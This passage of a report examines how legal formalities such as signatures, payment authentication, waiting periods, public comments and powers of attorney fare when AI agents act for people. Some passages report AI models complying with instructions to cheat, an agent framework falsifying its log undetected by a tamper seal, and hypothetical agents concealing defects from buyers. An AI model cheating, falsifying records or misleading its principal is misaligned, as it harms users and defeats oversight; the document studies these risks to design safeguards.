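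This rule would probably have helped Quoine's customers more than the majority's test did. The customers could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, and a reasonable trader in B2C2's position would have known that. Article 8 is therefore closer to Mance's dissent. B2C2 could have replied that article 8 applies "unless otherwise agreed", and that the customers had accepted terms making trades irreversible.

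The first condition may also become harder to satisfy. Users now know that AI agents sometimes make strange mistakes, so a supplier could argue that the café should have expected one. Courts would do better to ask whether the café could have expected this kind of order, because otherwise the rule would protect users less as the risk became better known. In a May 2026 note on merging its electronic commerce texts, UNCITRAL (2026) included article 8 in the draft and suggested that the rule on attribution might apply outside contracts.

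### Approving a payment

Paying is often harder to automate than agreeing to pay. In the EU, a contract may bind someone who never saw it, but their bank will often ask them to approve the payment. The second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, generally requires "strong customer authentication" when a customer makes an electronic payment. The customer must prove their identity with at least two independent factors from different categories: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

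For online payments, the approval must also be linked to a specific amount and payee. The bank shows the customer both, and the approval produces a code that works only for that combination. If a thief changes the payee or the shop raises the price, the code fails. This ties the approval to the terms more closely than an ordinary signature does, since someone can swap a page in a signed contract.

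Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies, is a technical standard for purchases by AI agents. It records the user's instructions in "mandates", digital documents with cryptographic signatures that reveal any later change. A cart mandate covers a particular purchase the user has seen. An intent mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent may make when the user is absent. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

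Suppose a hiker in Lyon asks an agent to find boots in size 42. It finds a pair for €128 plus €7 delivery. The shop signs the contents of the cart, promising to supply the boots for €135. The hiker checks the cart on a phone and approves it with a fingerprint, which creates the cart mandate. The phone and the fingerprint can also satisfy the bank's requirement for two kinds of proof, if the bank accepts that method and links the approval to this shop and the €135 total. Otherwise, the hiker has to approve the payment again in the bank's app.

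Suppose the hiker thinks €135 is too much. On Sunday the hiker signs an intent mandate that lets the agent buy the same boots from any shop for up to €120, including delivery, before Friday. At 3 a.m. on Thursday, a shop in Turin cuts its price to €110. Delivery is €7, so the total is €117, and the agent buys the boots. The intent mandate is good evidence that the hiker authorised the purchase, and anyone can compare it with the order.

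But on Sunday the hiker did not approve a payment of €117 to the shop in Turin, so that approval does not meet the linking rule. The bank could send a request to the hiker's phone, but the hiker is asleep and the price may have risen by breakfast. There are several ways around this, none of them a perfect fit:

- Payments of up to €30 can be exempt, which is no use for these boots.
- A payment provider with a low fraud rate can skip strong authentication for payments it considers low-risk. For a card payment of €117, its fraud rate must be no higher than 0.06%.
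- The hiker can put a shop on a list of trusted payees at the bank, but only after choosing the shop.
- The hiker can approve a block of €120 on a card for a named shop, which then charges €117. This also requires knowing the shop in advance.
- A shop can collect a payment itself under an earlier agreement that the customer approved with strong authentication, as with a gym membership. It is unclear whether this covers a purchase whose timing and seller the customer's own agent chose.

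The linking rule therefore keeps the payer personally deciding on each payment unless an exception applies, while under an intent mandate the payer decides only on limits. For boots, a limit of €120 seems enough protection. It would protect the hiker less if they had signed fifty such mandates and forgotten them, because the payments could together empty the account while each stayed within its limit. A monthly cap across all the mandates would address this.

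Even a good mandate does not settle every dispute. If a fault makes the agent pay €170, the hiker could tell the bank that the payment exceeded the mandate's €120 limit, and the bank might have to refund it. But the shop could still claim that the agent had made a valid contract for €170. Whether the hiker owes the money is a separate question from whether the hiker authorised the payment, and it depends on rules such as UNCITRAL's. The claim would be weak if the shop had seen the limit before accepting the order.

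The EU is replacing its payment rules, but the system set up by the 2015 directive will still govern payments in 2026. Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, and it will apply only after a long transition period. The Commission's original proposal kept strong authentication and dealt more explicitly with payments that shops collect under an earlier agreement with the customer. Google's protocol is a voluntary standard and cannot exempt a bank from any of these rules. Its first version focused on card payments with the user present. In January 2026, Google and several large retailers launched a broader shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which is designed to work with the earlier protocol.

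Neither the bank's check nor the mandate can make a vague instruction precise. If the hiker asked for size 42 and the agent buys 41, the mandate proves what the hiker asked for. But if the hiker had asked only for "comfortable boots at a fair price", the instruction would fail the two-clerks test, and even an intact mandate would not show which pair the hiker had agreed to buy.

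## Waiting periods and effort: procedures that slow people down

The bank's request to the sleeping hiker's phone may delay a purchase by a few hours, though nobody designed it to give the hiker time to think. Other procedures include a waiting period. The Public Guardian, for example, normally waits four weeks before registering a lasting power of attorney. Many also take effort, such as finding the right form, filling it in and posting it. An assistant can take over that effort but cannot shorten the waiting period.

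People have always been able to hire help with paperwork, but it cost money, so most did the work themselves or gave up. An AI agent can fill in a form in seconds for almost nothing, so tedious forms will slow or deter people much less than they used to. Fixed waiting periods will still take just as long.

### Waiting for a handgun

Some American states make handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before they can collect the gun. Anger and suicidal impulses often pass quickly, so a short delay might prevent a death without stopping anyone from owning a gun.

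Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, collected every change to waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. They compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes over the same years in other states, adjusting for factors like poverty and alcohol consumption. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17%, or about 36 a year in an average state, and gun suicides by 7–11%.

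A state might choose to pass a gun law just as violence is about to fall anyway. The Brady Act, a federal law, avoided this problem by creating a new five-day wait in 19 states that had not chosen it, from February 1994 to November 1998. The estimated fall in gun homicides was again 17%. The Act also required background checks, which the researchers tried to account for separately. Killings by other means did not change significantly, so people who had to wait for a gun apparently did not turn to other weapons.

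The finding on suicides was weaker. It did not hold up when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend, and some of their models suggested that people partly switched to other methods.

Later work casts doubt on the homicide figure too. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimated that gun homicides were only 1% lower from the fifth year after a waiting period began. The plausible range ran from 13% lower to 14% higher, which excludes a 17% fall. Gun suicides were an estimated 2% lower, but the true effect could also be zero. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* concludes that waiting periods may reduce gun suicides but that the evidence on homicides is limited, which is almost the reverse of what Luca and colleagues found. Waiting periods probably prevent some deaths, but nobody can yet say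 with confidence how many or of which kind.

An AI agent could complete a gun buyer's paperwork, but the buyer would still have to wait. But a waiting period only delays each act; it doesn't limit how many can be under way at once. If a permit took five days, a company's agent could file a hundred applications on Monday and have all the permits by Saturday. It could also apply for permits before anyone had decided to use them.

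A delay gives people time to think only if they know about it. Gun buyers normally know, because they have to go back to the shop. Someone whose agent applies for a loan on Monday and accepts it on Thursday may not have thought about the loan in between.

### The right to change one's mind

Consumer law often gives buyers a few days to cancel after a sale. England introduced this "cooling-off" right for hire purchase in 1964, and American states began to copy it a year later. A federal rule gives buyers three days to cancel most door-to-door sales. Its supporters argued that salespeople exploited good manners, and that customers at home couldn't walk away as they could in a shop.

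*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) reports a survey that asked businesses how often customers used their right to cancel. Of the 155 that said they gave written notice of the right, mostly home improvement contractors, 35% said nobody ever cancelled, and nearly three quarters put the rate at 2% or less. Customers seemed more likely to cancel when sellers also mentioned the right aloud. Among sellers who relied on written notice alone, 53% said nobody cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also brought it up in conversation. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

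These figures are rough because only about one in nine of the businesses the researchers called agreed to answer, and those businesses were describing their own customers. The right may still have value even if few buyers use it. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that sellers may offer better deals because they know buyers can back out.

But some unhappy buyers do nothing. Sovern describes a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, none of whom reported using the federal rule to cancel. Only 28 were less than very satisfied with their purchase, and most of them took no action. When asked why, 63% said they weren't that dissatisfied, but 27% had not wanted to offend the salesperson and 19% thought acting was too much trouble. In Australian research that Harrison describes in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, people with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when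 they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

A compulsory wait and a right to cancel have opposite effects on someone who does nothing. A gun buyer who never returns to the shop after the wait has no gun, but a homeowner who lets a three-day cancellation period pass is bound by a contract for a new kitchen. To cancel, the homeowner has to remember the right, write to the seller and perhaps have an awkward conversation. A compulsory wait therefore protects people who are passive or embarrassed, but it also delays everyone who was sure from the start.

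In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to require a pause before people borrowed against their homes, by making lenders disclose the terms at least three days before completing the loan. When negotiators from the House and Senate settled the final text, they replaced this with the Truth in Lending Act's three-day right to cancel, and did not explain why in their report.

An AI agent could make the right to cancel more useful. It could find the deadline in the kitchen contract, ask the homeowner on the second evening whether they still wanted the kitchen, and send the cancellation so that nobody had to face the salesperson. But it could also sign contracts with five builders and then cancel four of the contracts. More than four fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about cost said the right had cost them little or nothing, but hardly anyone was using it then.

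### Twenty-two million comments

Effort can also protect an institution, even unintentionally, from more paperwork than it can handle. Before making a rule, an American federal agency generally has to publish a proposal and invite public comments. It must then consider the relevant points and respond to the significant ones. Commenting needs no fee, witness or notary, but few people will spend an evening writing to the government about, say, the tax treatment of partnerships. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report for the body that advises federal agencies on procedure (ACUS), gives the example of an agency that typically receives only a few dozen comments.

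In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking websites or charging companies more for faster access to customers. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general investigated and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

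There were fake comments on both sides. Broadband for America, an industry group that wanted the repeal, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of them. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes how the work passed through chains of contractors. At the end of one chain, a small advertising company claimed that 1.5 million people had agreed to let it send comments in their names, but none had. The company had copied about 1.4 million of the names and addresses from stolen records posted online, and most of the others from an earlier campaign. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Three other contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million.

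A 19-year-old student in California used automated software and invented names to submit another 7.7 million comments, all in favour of net neutrality, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Investigators could not trace a further 1.6 million comments on the same side.

Software that submits comments in bulk needs only some wording, a supply of names and a way to submit the form repeatedly. The FCC accepted comments directly from other people's programs, and such interfaces made fraud easier, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020). The article also mentions a template with 13 places where the wording could change, each with two to six options, for a total of 419,904 possible comments.

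Analysts could still learn from the comments by setting aside the repeated text. Techdirt's *98.5% Of Original Comments To The FCC Oppose Killing Net Neutrality* (2017) quotes an analysis that found form letters made up as much as 89.8% of the comments against repeal and 99.6% of those for it. Among the unique comments, eWeek reported, more than 1.5 million favoured keeping the rules and fewer than 24,000 favoured repeal. The FCC repealed the rules despite this opposition. In 2017, original wording was a fair sign that somebody had made the effort to write, though the analysts warned that the FCC had not verified commenters' identities.

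The number of comments has no legal force, because agencies must consider arguments but need not count supporters. The industry campaign wanted numbers for political reasons. According to its internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The effort of writing comments had always kept the volume down, so nobody had set a limit.

### When every comment is different

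ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) recommended that agencies use software to group identical comments, label comments they know a computer wrote, and test whether commenters are human. It also said that people should be able to report comments sent in their names without permission.

Some of this advice is now out of date. Schneier (2021) pointed out that investigators caught the 2017 fakes because the comments were fairly crude, and warned that AI could produce convincing ones in bulk. A language model can write each comment from scratch, so the software has no duplicates to group. AI agents can also solve many of the puzzles that websites use to keep out machines.

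Cohn reported in *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (July 2026) that the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service were receiving an overwhelming number of comments, many of them generated by AI. The agencies can't simply discard these, because any of them might raise a point that a court would expect the agencies to have answered.

A huge comment total does not prove that AI was involved, or even that the comments exist. In 2026 reporters wrote that proposed changes to federal grant rules had drawn 500,000 comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, put the true figure at just over 164,000. The government's website had let anyone who attached a file say how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and had added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad tested this and raised one count from 310 to over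 a million by the next day. The agency that runs the site removed that option in September.

Even 164,000 comments is unusual. Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the number of comments on a proposal rarely reaches six figures, and that a large total can hide the few comments with information an agency could use.

Where effort no longer keeps the number of applications down, some institutions can set a limit instead. In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States, announced that it would accept at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI tools had made this possible. It also said it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI. The cap is much easier to enforce than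 the rule about AI, because applicants have to identify themselves, while it is hard to prove how someone wrote a text.

A cap on the number of comments per person would not have stopped the student in California, who could give each comment a new name. The FCC would also have had to check identities, which would discourage some people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an engineer who wants to criticise their employer's safety record.

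### Useful inefficiency, and the people it keeps out

Ohm and Frankle (2018), in *Desirable Inefficiency*, argue that some computer systems are slow for good reasons. The stock exchange IEX sends every order through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays trades by 350 millionths of a second. The delay is meant to stop very fast traders from exploiting everyone else. After several wrong passcodes, an iPhone makes people wait, for a minute at first and eventually for an hour. This may delay the owner by a few minutes, but it would prevent a thief from ever getting through every combination.

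Another of their examples is a 1992 proposal by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor to reduce junk email by making the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message. If a puzzle took ten seconds, somebody writing to a friend would hardly notice, but a million messages would keep one computer busy for almost four months. The effort of writing to an agency used to limit mass commenting in much the same way. A person with something to say could write a comment in an evening, but writing 7.7 million of them would have taken far more than a lifetime.

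Ohm and Frankle confine their theory to digital systems, so it applies to legal procedures only by analogy. Still, any office that receives applications would benefit from their point that designers can adjust the amount of inefficiency and increase it with each attempt. They also admit that a filter like this will always stop some people it should let through.

That is a serious problem when the procedure controls access to money people are owed. Researchers call the work, confusion and stress of dealing with government "administrative burden", and experiments have measured what happens when someone else takes on part of it.

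American students have to complete a long federal form to get financial aid for college. In *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, Bettinger, Long, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2012) arranged for tax preparers to help randomly chosen low-income families with the form, using figures from the tax returns they had just prepared. Among high school seniors, 36% of those whose families got help completed two years of college within the next three years, compared with 28% of those whose families did not. Giving families information about aid without helping them with the form made no significant difference.

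*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied 30,000 older people who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those who received neither a letter nor help enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received a letter saying that they probably qualified and 18% of those who were also offered help with applying. The people who enrolled because of the letter or the help had higher incomes and better health, on average, than those who enrolled without either. This gives some support to the view that paperwork selects the people who need a benefit most. But the people who enrolled because of the letter or the help also qualified, and Congress had not made persistence a requirement for receiving food assistance.

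An AI agent could offer similar help to almost everyone at very low cost. This may already be happening with complaints. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026, and attributes the increase to ordinary people using AI. The total alone doesn't show whether AI use caused the increase or how many complaints were justified.

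Making benefit claims easy is safer than making public comments easy. A pensioner normally needs only one food assistance claim at a time, and the office already has to check their identity and income. An agent that fills in the form therefore adds a claim the office should have been ready for. The office may still need more staff, and the programme may need more money. A government that has relied on eligible people giving up would have to pay what it promised or openly reduce the benefit.

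## Which reasons still hold when an AI agent acts

Nobody loses much if an AI agent takes over paperwork whose only effect was to stop eligible people from claiming food assistance. Most of the other formalities exist for better reasons, and an agent affects each reason differently. For example, an agent can leave excellent evidence of a transaction that its principal never thought about. The table compares the seven cases.

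| Case | Main reasons for the requirement | Presence required | When the human must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wills (England) | Evidence, caution, protection | Personal decision, and personal appearance before two witnesses | When signing or acknowledging the finished will |
| Notarised documents (US) | Proof of identity, some protection | Personal appearance, by video in most states | When acknowledging or swearing to the document |
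| Presidential autopen | Evidence of who decided | Personal decision | When approving the final text |
| Lasting powers of attorney (England) | Protection, caution | Personal decision, and personal appearance before a witness | When granting the power, but not for each later use |
| Marriage, voting and oaths | Consent, equality between voters, testing what a witness knows | Personal decision; also personal performance for oaths | Usually at the act itself |
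| Contracts made by software | Evidence | None for most contracts | When putting the program to use, and sometimes when paying |
| Waiting periods | Caution | None from the delay itself | After the delay, if something still needs doing, such as collecting a gun |

The cases differ mainly in how much the person knows about the final act when they approve it, as the last column shows. A testator approves a finished will, but someone who grants a power of attorney or sets up a purchasing program may never see the terms of the deals that follow. Proxy marriage falls in between, because the absent soldier gives authority before the wedding but has already chosen the spouse.

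Channelling is the easiest of the classic reasons to preserve, because software can produce and recognise a standard form at least as well as a person can.

### Whether signing makes people think

An agent can complete a legal formality without its principal thinking at all. How much this matters depends on whether people think when they sign for themselves. The best-known experiments on signing measure honesty rather than thought, on the theory that signing reminds people they are answerable for what they write.

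Eileen Chou, a researcher at the University of Virginia, compared handwritten and electronic signatures in seven studies, published in 2015 as *What’s in a name?*. In one, about 60 people privately rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total, which set how many tickets they got in a $50 raffle. Beforehand, half signed the instructions by hand and half signed electronically. Honest reports would average 13. The hand-signers averaged 12.89 and the electronic signers 14.97, according to Goedert, Nolan and Algrim, in *What’s a Signature Worth?*

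BrandKnew's *Is Your E-Signature Making You A Liar?* describes the other studies. In one, 73 people marked their own maths tests, and invisible ink revealed who had cheated. None of those who signed by hand cheated, compared with 18% of those who typed their names and 15% of those who signed nothing. In another, 270 people reported the results of 20 virtual coin flips. Those who ticked a box, used a PIN or typed their names claimed between 54% and 59% heads, while those who drew a signature with a mouse claimed close to 50%.

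Chou attributes the effect to people seeing more of themselves in a handwritten signature. If that is right, a signature that an agent adds should have no such effect on anyone. But the samples were small and the stakes trivial. If the three groups in the maths study were about equal in size, 18% was only four people. In the dice study, the hand-signers also read their instructions on paper while the others read them on a screen, which may have affected the results. In a larger study of 312 people, 58% of hand-signers cheated, compared with 69.8% of those who chose their own PIN, but UVA Batten's *Professor Chou Studies the Psychological Power of the Signature* notes that this difference was not statistically significant.

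In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported a related finding, which has since been discredited, that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 students, used a mock tax form on which students claimed pay and travel expenses. A third experiment used mileage reports from 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which looked like honesty because higher mileage usually means a higher premium.

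Governments began moving signature boxes. Then *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 people, including a repeat of the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, and found no effect. The team, which included all five of the original researchers, also noticed that the average odometer readings of the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog about research methods, published evidence of fraud in the insurance data, and the journal retracted the original paper. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later presented signs of tampering in the data from the first laboratory experiment.

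The failed replication concerns where on a form people sign, and Kristal and colleagues did not have enough evidence to say whether signing is better than not signing. The evidence about what people promise is firmer. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people playing a tax game for money. Ten oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the rest made no significant difference. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, another set of experiments, found a small benefit on average, but in one study the oath made people less honest. The effect of a box marked "I agree" is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a well-worded declaration, and we can't learn much about deliberation from either.

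How people give instructions may matter more than how they sign them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Of those who told a program exactly what to report for each roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. Of those who instead set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", 15% chose full accuracy.

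People usually give AI agents instructions in ordinary language. In a later experiment, about a quarter of such instructions asked for cheating, a similar share to that found with explicit rules. The result for the dial is still a reason for caution about goals such as "get the best price", because someone who sets only a goal can avoid thinking about what reaching it will involve.

### Who acted, and for whom

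A notary who checks a driving licence establishes who the signer is. When an agent acts, a court or bank may also need to know which software acted and whether the principal authorised this particular act. Neither a successful login nor a delegation token fully establishes any of these facts.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) therefore treats proving the identity of the software and proving the identity of the human behind it as separate steps. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) further divides the software side into the model (the trained system), the agent (that model with particular instructions and tools) and the running instance (one copy at work). These distinctions matter when something goes wrong. If an agent sells shares that its owner wanted to keep, the cause could be a fault in the model, altered instructions, or a copy that a thief was running.

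Even perfect identification would not show that the sale was authorised. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard that could trace authority through a chain of agents back to a person. They also cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys, which are passwords for programs. If five agents use the same key, nobody can tell from the key which one sold the shares.

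Several designs would help. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes digital credentials whose limits an agent can tighten but not loosen when it passes work to another agent. In some of these systems, though, a language model helps choose the original limits, so the cryptography would enforce a limit that the principal never chose.

### What a log can prove

Witnesses to a will see a few minutes of the testator's life and may remember little of it ten years later, while an agent's log could contain every message, search and draft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to record even the plans an agent rejected, and to let users inspect what it did for them. Current practice falls well short of this. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that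 a malicious add-on can overwrite.

A log may be false from the start, so preventing later changes is only part of the solution. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, the programs that run a model and carry out its actions. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The study then added a tamper-detecting seal to one framework and made that framework falsify its log in 28 runs. The seal passed verification every time because nobody had changed the log after the framework wrote it.

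Careful reading did not help much either. When the researchers altered genuine logs, the AI reader that was best at telling altered logs from genuine ones caught about half of the alterations, and a human panel caught 37%. It worked far better to have separate software keep a second record of the traffic between the framework and the model. In one test, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine logs. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from someone with no stake in the result, and the law of wills follows a similar principle when it cancels a gift to someone who witnessed the will. A bank or solicitor, and not just the company that supplies the agent, should therefore hold a record of any important act.

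*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log shows that an employee clicked to confirm one email, but the separate system that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The firm's claim is therefore false under its own policy, whatever the employee meant by the click. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle such a claim.

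Zhao also notes that no log can establish what the person who approved an action understood. A video of the principal explaining the deal in their own words would be better evidence of that than any number of clicks.

### Who would notice pressure

People who sell a house or move their savings normally meet several other people, such as a clerk, a solicitor or an estate agent. Most of these people have no duty to look for coercion, but any of them might notice that a customer seems frightened and refuse to continue. If an AI agent handles the whole transaction, there may be nobody to notice that the customer is frightened.

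Köbis and colleagues hired people to carry out other people's instructions. About half of those told to cheat as much as possible refused, although they would have earned more by obeying. The AI models tested mostly complied. Those models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far out of date, and explicit prohibitions made them comply less often, so the figures do not describe current agents. But the results do show that human intermediaries can be a safeguard, even when they were hired only to carry out instructions.

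An AI system could do part of this work, and might do some of it better than a hurried notary. It could talk to an elderly woman for an hour in her first language and ask the same questions again a week later. It might notice that she had always written about leaving her house to both children and now wanted to leave it to one. But it could not see a son standing behind the camera, and the son might be the one typing. An agent he had set up for her should not do the checking either, just as he could not be her certificate provider.

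A separate system, run by somebody with no interest in the transaction, could be a useful first check if it can stop the transaction and call in a person. Human checks are not always reliable either. The friend who certified KA's powers of attorney did so without forming an opinion. But until software has been tested against careful human interviewers on cases of real coercion, it should supplement the human meeting for people at risk, not replace it.

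### Time and effort

AI agents remove the effort a formality requires, but they don't remove a fixed delay. Lawmakers who relied on effort to make people think will therefore need to require a delay instead. The safest kind of delay ends with a direct question to the principal, and the act does not take effect unless the principal answers. Where lawmakers relied on effort to limit the number of acts, they will need to set a cap.

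### Selling the family home

Suppose a widow in Leeds tells an AI agent, "Sell the house for the best price you can get, and at least £300,000." The agent can use her email and bank account and add her electronic signature to documents. The five concerns (deliberation, identity, evidence, protection and friction) arise at different stages of the sale.

Something similar happened with a human agent in *McLaughlin v Duffill*, a Court of Appeal case reproduced by Estates Gazette. Ms Duffill lived in Hertfordshire and wanted to sell her house in Stockport. In 2006 she asked a firm of estate agents to auction it with a reserve price of £140,000, but it did not sell. After some telephone calls, a member of the firm signed a contract on her behalf to sell it to Mr McLaughlin for £115,000. Duffill said she had never authorised this.

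The trial judge believed the estate agent and the buyer, and found that Duffill had given authority orally. The Court of Appeal held that this was enough, because the 1989 Act lets somebody else sign a land contract for the seller without written authority. Duffill told the court that this amounted to "a conveyance by an estate agent". She would probably have won under California's equal dignity rule.

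When the widow instructs her AI agent, the main concerns are identity and protection. Someone needs to establish that she gave the instruction, and that her son did not type it or tell her what to type. A short private conversation with an independent person would do this best. She should also say expressly whether the AI agent may sign a binding contract for her. Estates Gazette explains that asking an estate agent to sell a property does not by itself authorise them to sign one. A court could read an instruction to software in the same way, but none appears to have done so, and the AI agent might take "sell the house" to include signing. She should keep a copy of the instruction somewhere the AI agent cannot change it.

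An owner selling a house used to have many chances to reconsider, for example while choosing an estate agent or clearing the loft for the photographs. An AI agent can arrange most of this work in an afternoon.

She needs to deliberate about the price. The agent might receive one offer of £312,000 from a cash buyer who wants her out in four weeks, and another of £325,000 from a family who must sell their own home first. Two careful clerks following her instruction could choose different buyers, so she has not yet made the choice and must make it herself. She must also check what the agent tells buyers. English sellers usually answer a questionnaire covering matters such as flooding and disputes with neighbours, and can be liable for false answers. An agent seeking the best price might leave out the winter when the cellar flooded, or might not know about it.

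The widow most needs to stop and think before she enters into the contract. Until then, she can normally withdraw, especially if the agent's emails are marked "subject to contract". Afterwards, a court can force her to complete the sale. In Duffill's case, the order allowed a judge to sign the transfer in her place. Because the contract has to contain all the agreed terms, the widow will have a complete document to read, including the buyer's name, the price and the moving date. She should approve that exact version, ideally after having it for a day or two, and if she does not reply there should be no contract. Her solicitor should keep a record of the approval.

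Under section 1 of the Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989, a human must already sign the transfer deed for the house in front of at least one witness. The signer could be the widow, someone acting at her direction and in her presence, or someone with a suitable power of attorney, but not the software. This step provides evidence and makes it harder for an impostor to transfer her house.

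Signing the deed before a witness does little to make a seller deliberate, because the contract has already bound her. The witness might notice that she is frightened, but she would already need a court's help to escape the sale. English law puts its strictest formality after the decision that matters most. This causes little trouble while sellers usually sign the contract themselves, but it will matter more if AI agents start signing contracts for them.

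### Whether one formal grant of authority is enough

One simplification would be to move every formality to the point when the widow authorizes the agent. She would prove her identity, talk to an independent person, hear the risks, sign before witnesses and wait a week. After that, the agent could do everything within its authority without asking her again. A single careful ceremony might well protect her better than repeated requests that she learns to approve without reading. Powers of attorney already work much like this.

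AP2, the payment standard that Google launched, already takes this approach to purchases made while the user is away. In a current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent signs the final terms with its own key, and the shop checks them against the limits that the user signed earlier. The authority should expire as soon as the task allows, and the agent must not use it for a second purchase unless the first was rejected. The screen where the user signs must run on conventional software, not a language model, which makes it harder for an agent to mislead the user about what they are signing.

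Authority given in advance is enough to buy a pair of boots, since the buyer does not mind which shop sells them. It can even be enough for a marriage if it names the spouse. In both cases, the person already knows everything that matters to them when they give the authority.

When the widow instructs the agent, there is no buyer, moving date or list of conditions. She could add more limits, such as a minimum of eight weeks before she has to leave, but she cannot foresee every combination of price, date and risk. If she gives up and authorises any sale that the agent thinks reasonable, she has approved the agent's judgment rather than the sale itself. Her circumstances may also change. If her daughter lost her job in March and wanted to move back in, an authority that the widow signed in January would still pass verification, and the agent might sell the house before she thought to cancel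 that authority.

People can already give a human attorney power to sell a house on whatever terms the attorney thinks right, but a human attorney is personally answerable for the sale, and one who heard about the daughter would probably telephone before signing. A lasting power of attorney is also meant for a time when the principal may be unable to decide, whereas the widow can still answer a message. Asking her adds a day or two to a sale that will affect the rest of her life. If she were going to be out of reach for months, she could appoint a person she trusts to approve the contract that the agent had negotiated.

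Leaving all the formalities until the end would not work either. By the time the contract is ready, the son may have chosen the agent, its instructions and the buyer, and his mother may feel it is too late to object. An independent person should therefore check for pressure when she gives the authority, and she should decide on the terms once they exist. Most purchases need neither step. A second approval is worthwhile only when the terms not known at the start matter to the person and the act would be hard to undo.

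## Formalities as a model for acts reserved from AI agents

The widow in Leeds could choose to approve the final contract for her house, or the law could require every seller to do so. In the second case, the sale would be a reserved act, meaning one that a rule requires a human to decide or perform even if an AI agent could do it. Reserved acts overlap with non-delegable ones such as voting, but the rules for reserved acts can be looser. A rule may accept any trained human instead of one particular person, and it may punish a breach with a fine but leave the act valid.

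### Rules that already require a human

If a football stadium's cameras match a visitor's face with a photograph of a banned fan, the stadium may not act on the match under article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. One of them can be the person operating the system. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match.

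The two witnesses to a will watch the same event together, whereas the stadium's staff have to check separately. Separate checks should catch more mistakes, as long as the second person does not just copy the first's answer. But EU or national law can drop the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate there.

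The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, either. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties for the group that includes face matching will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

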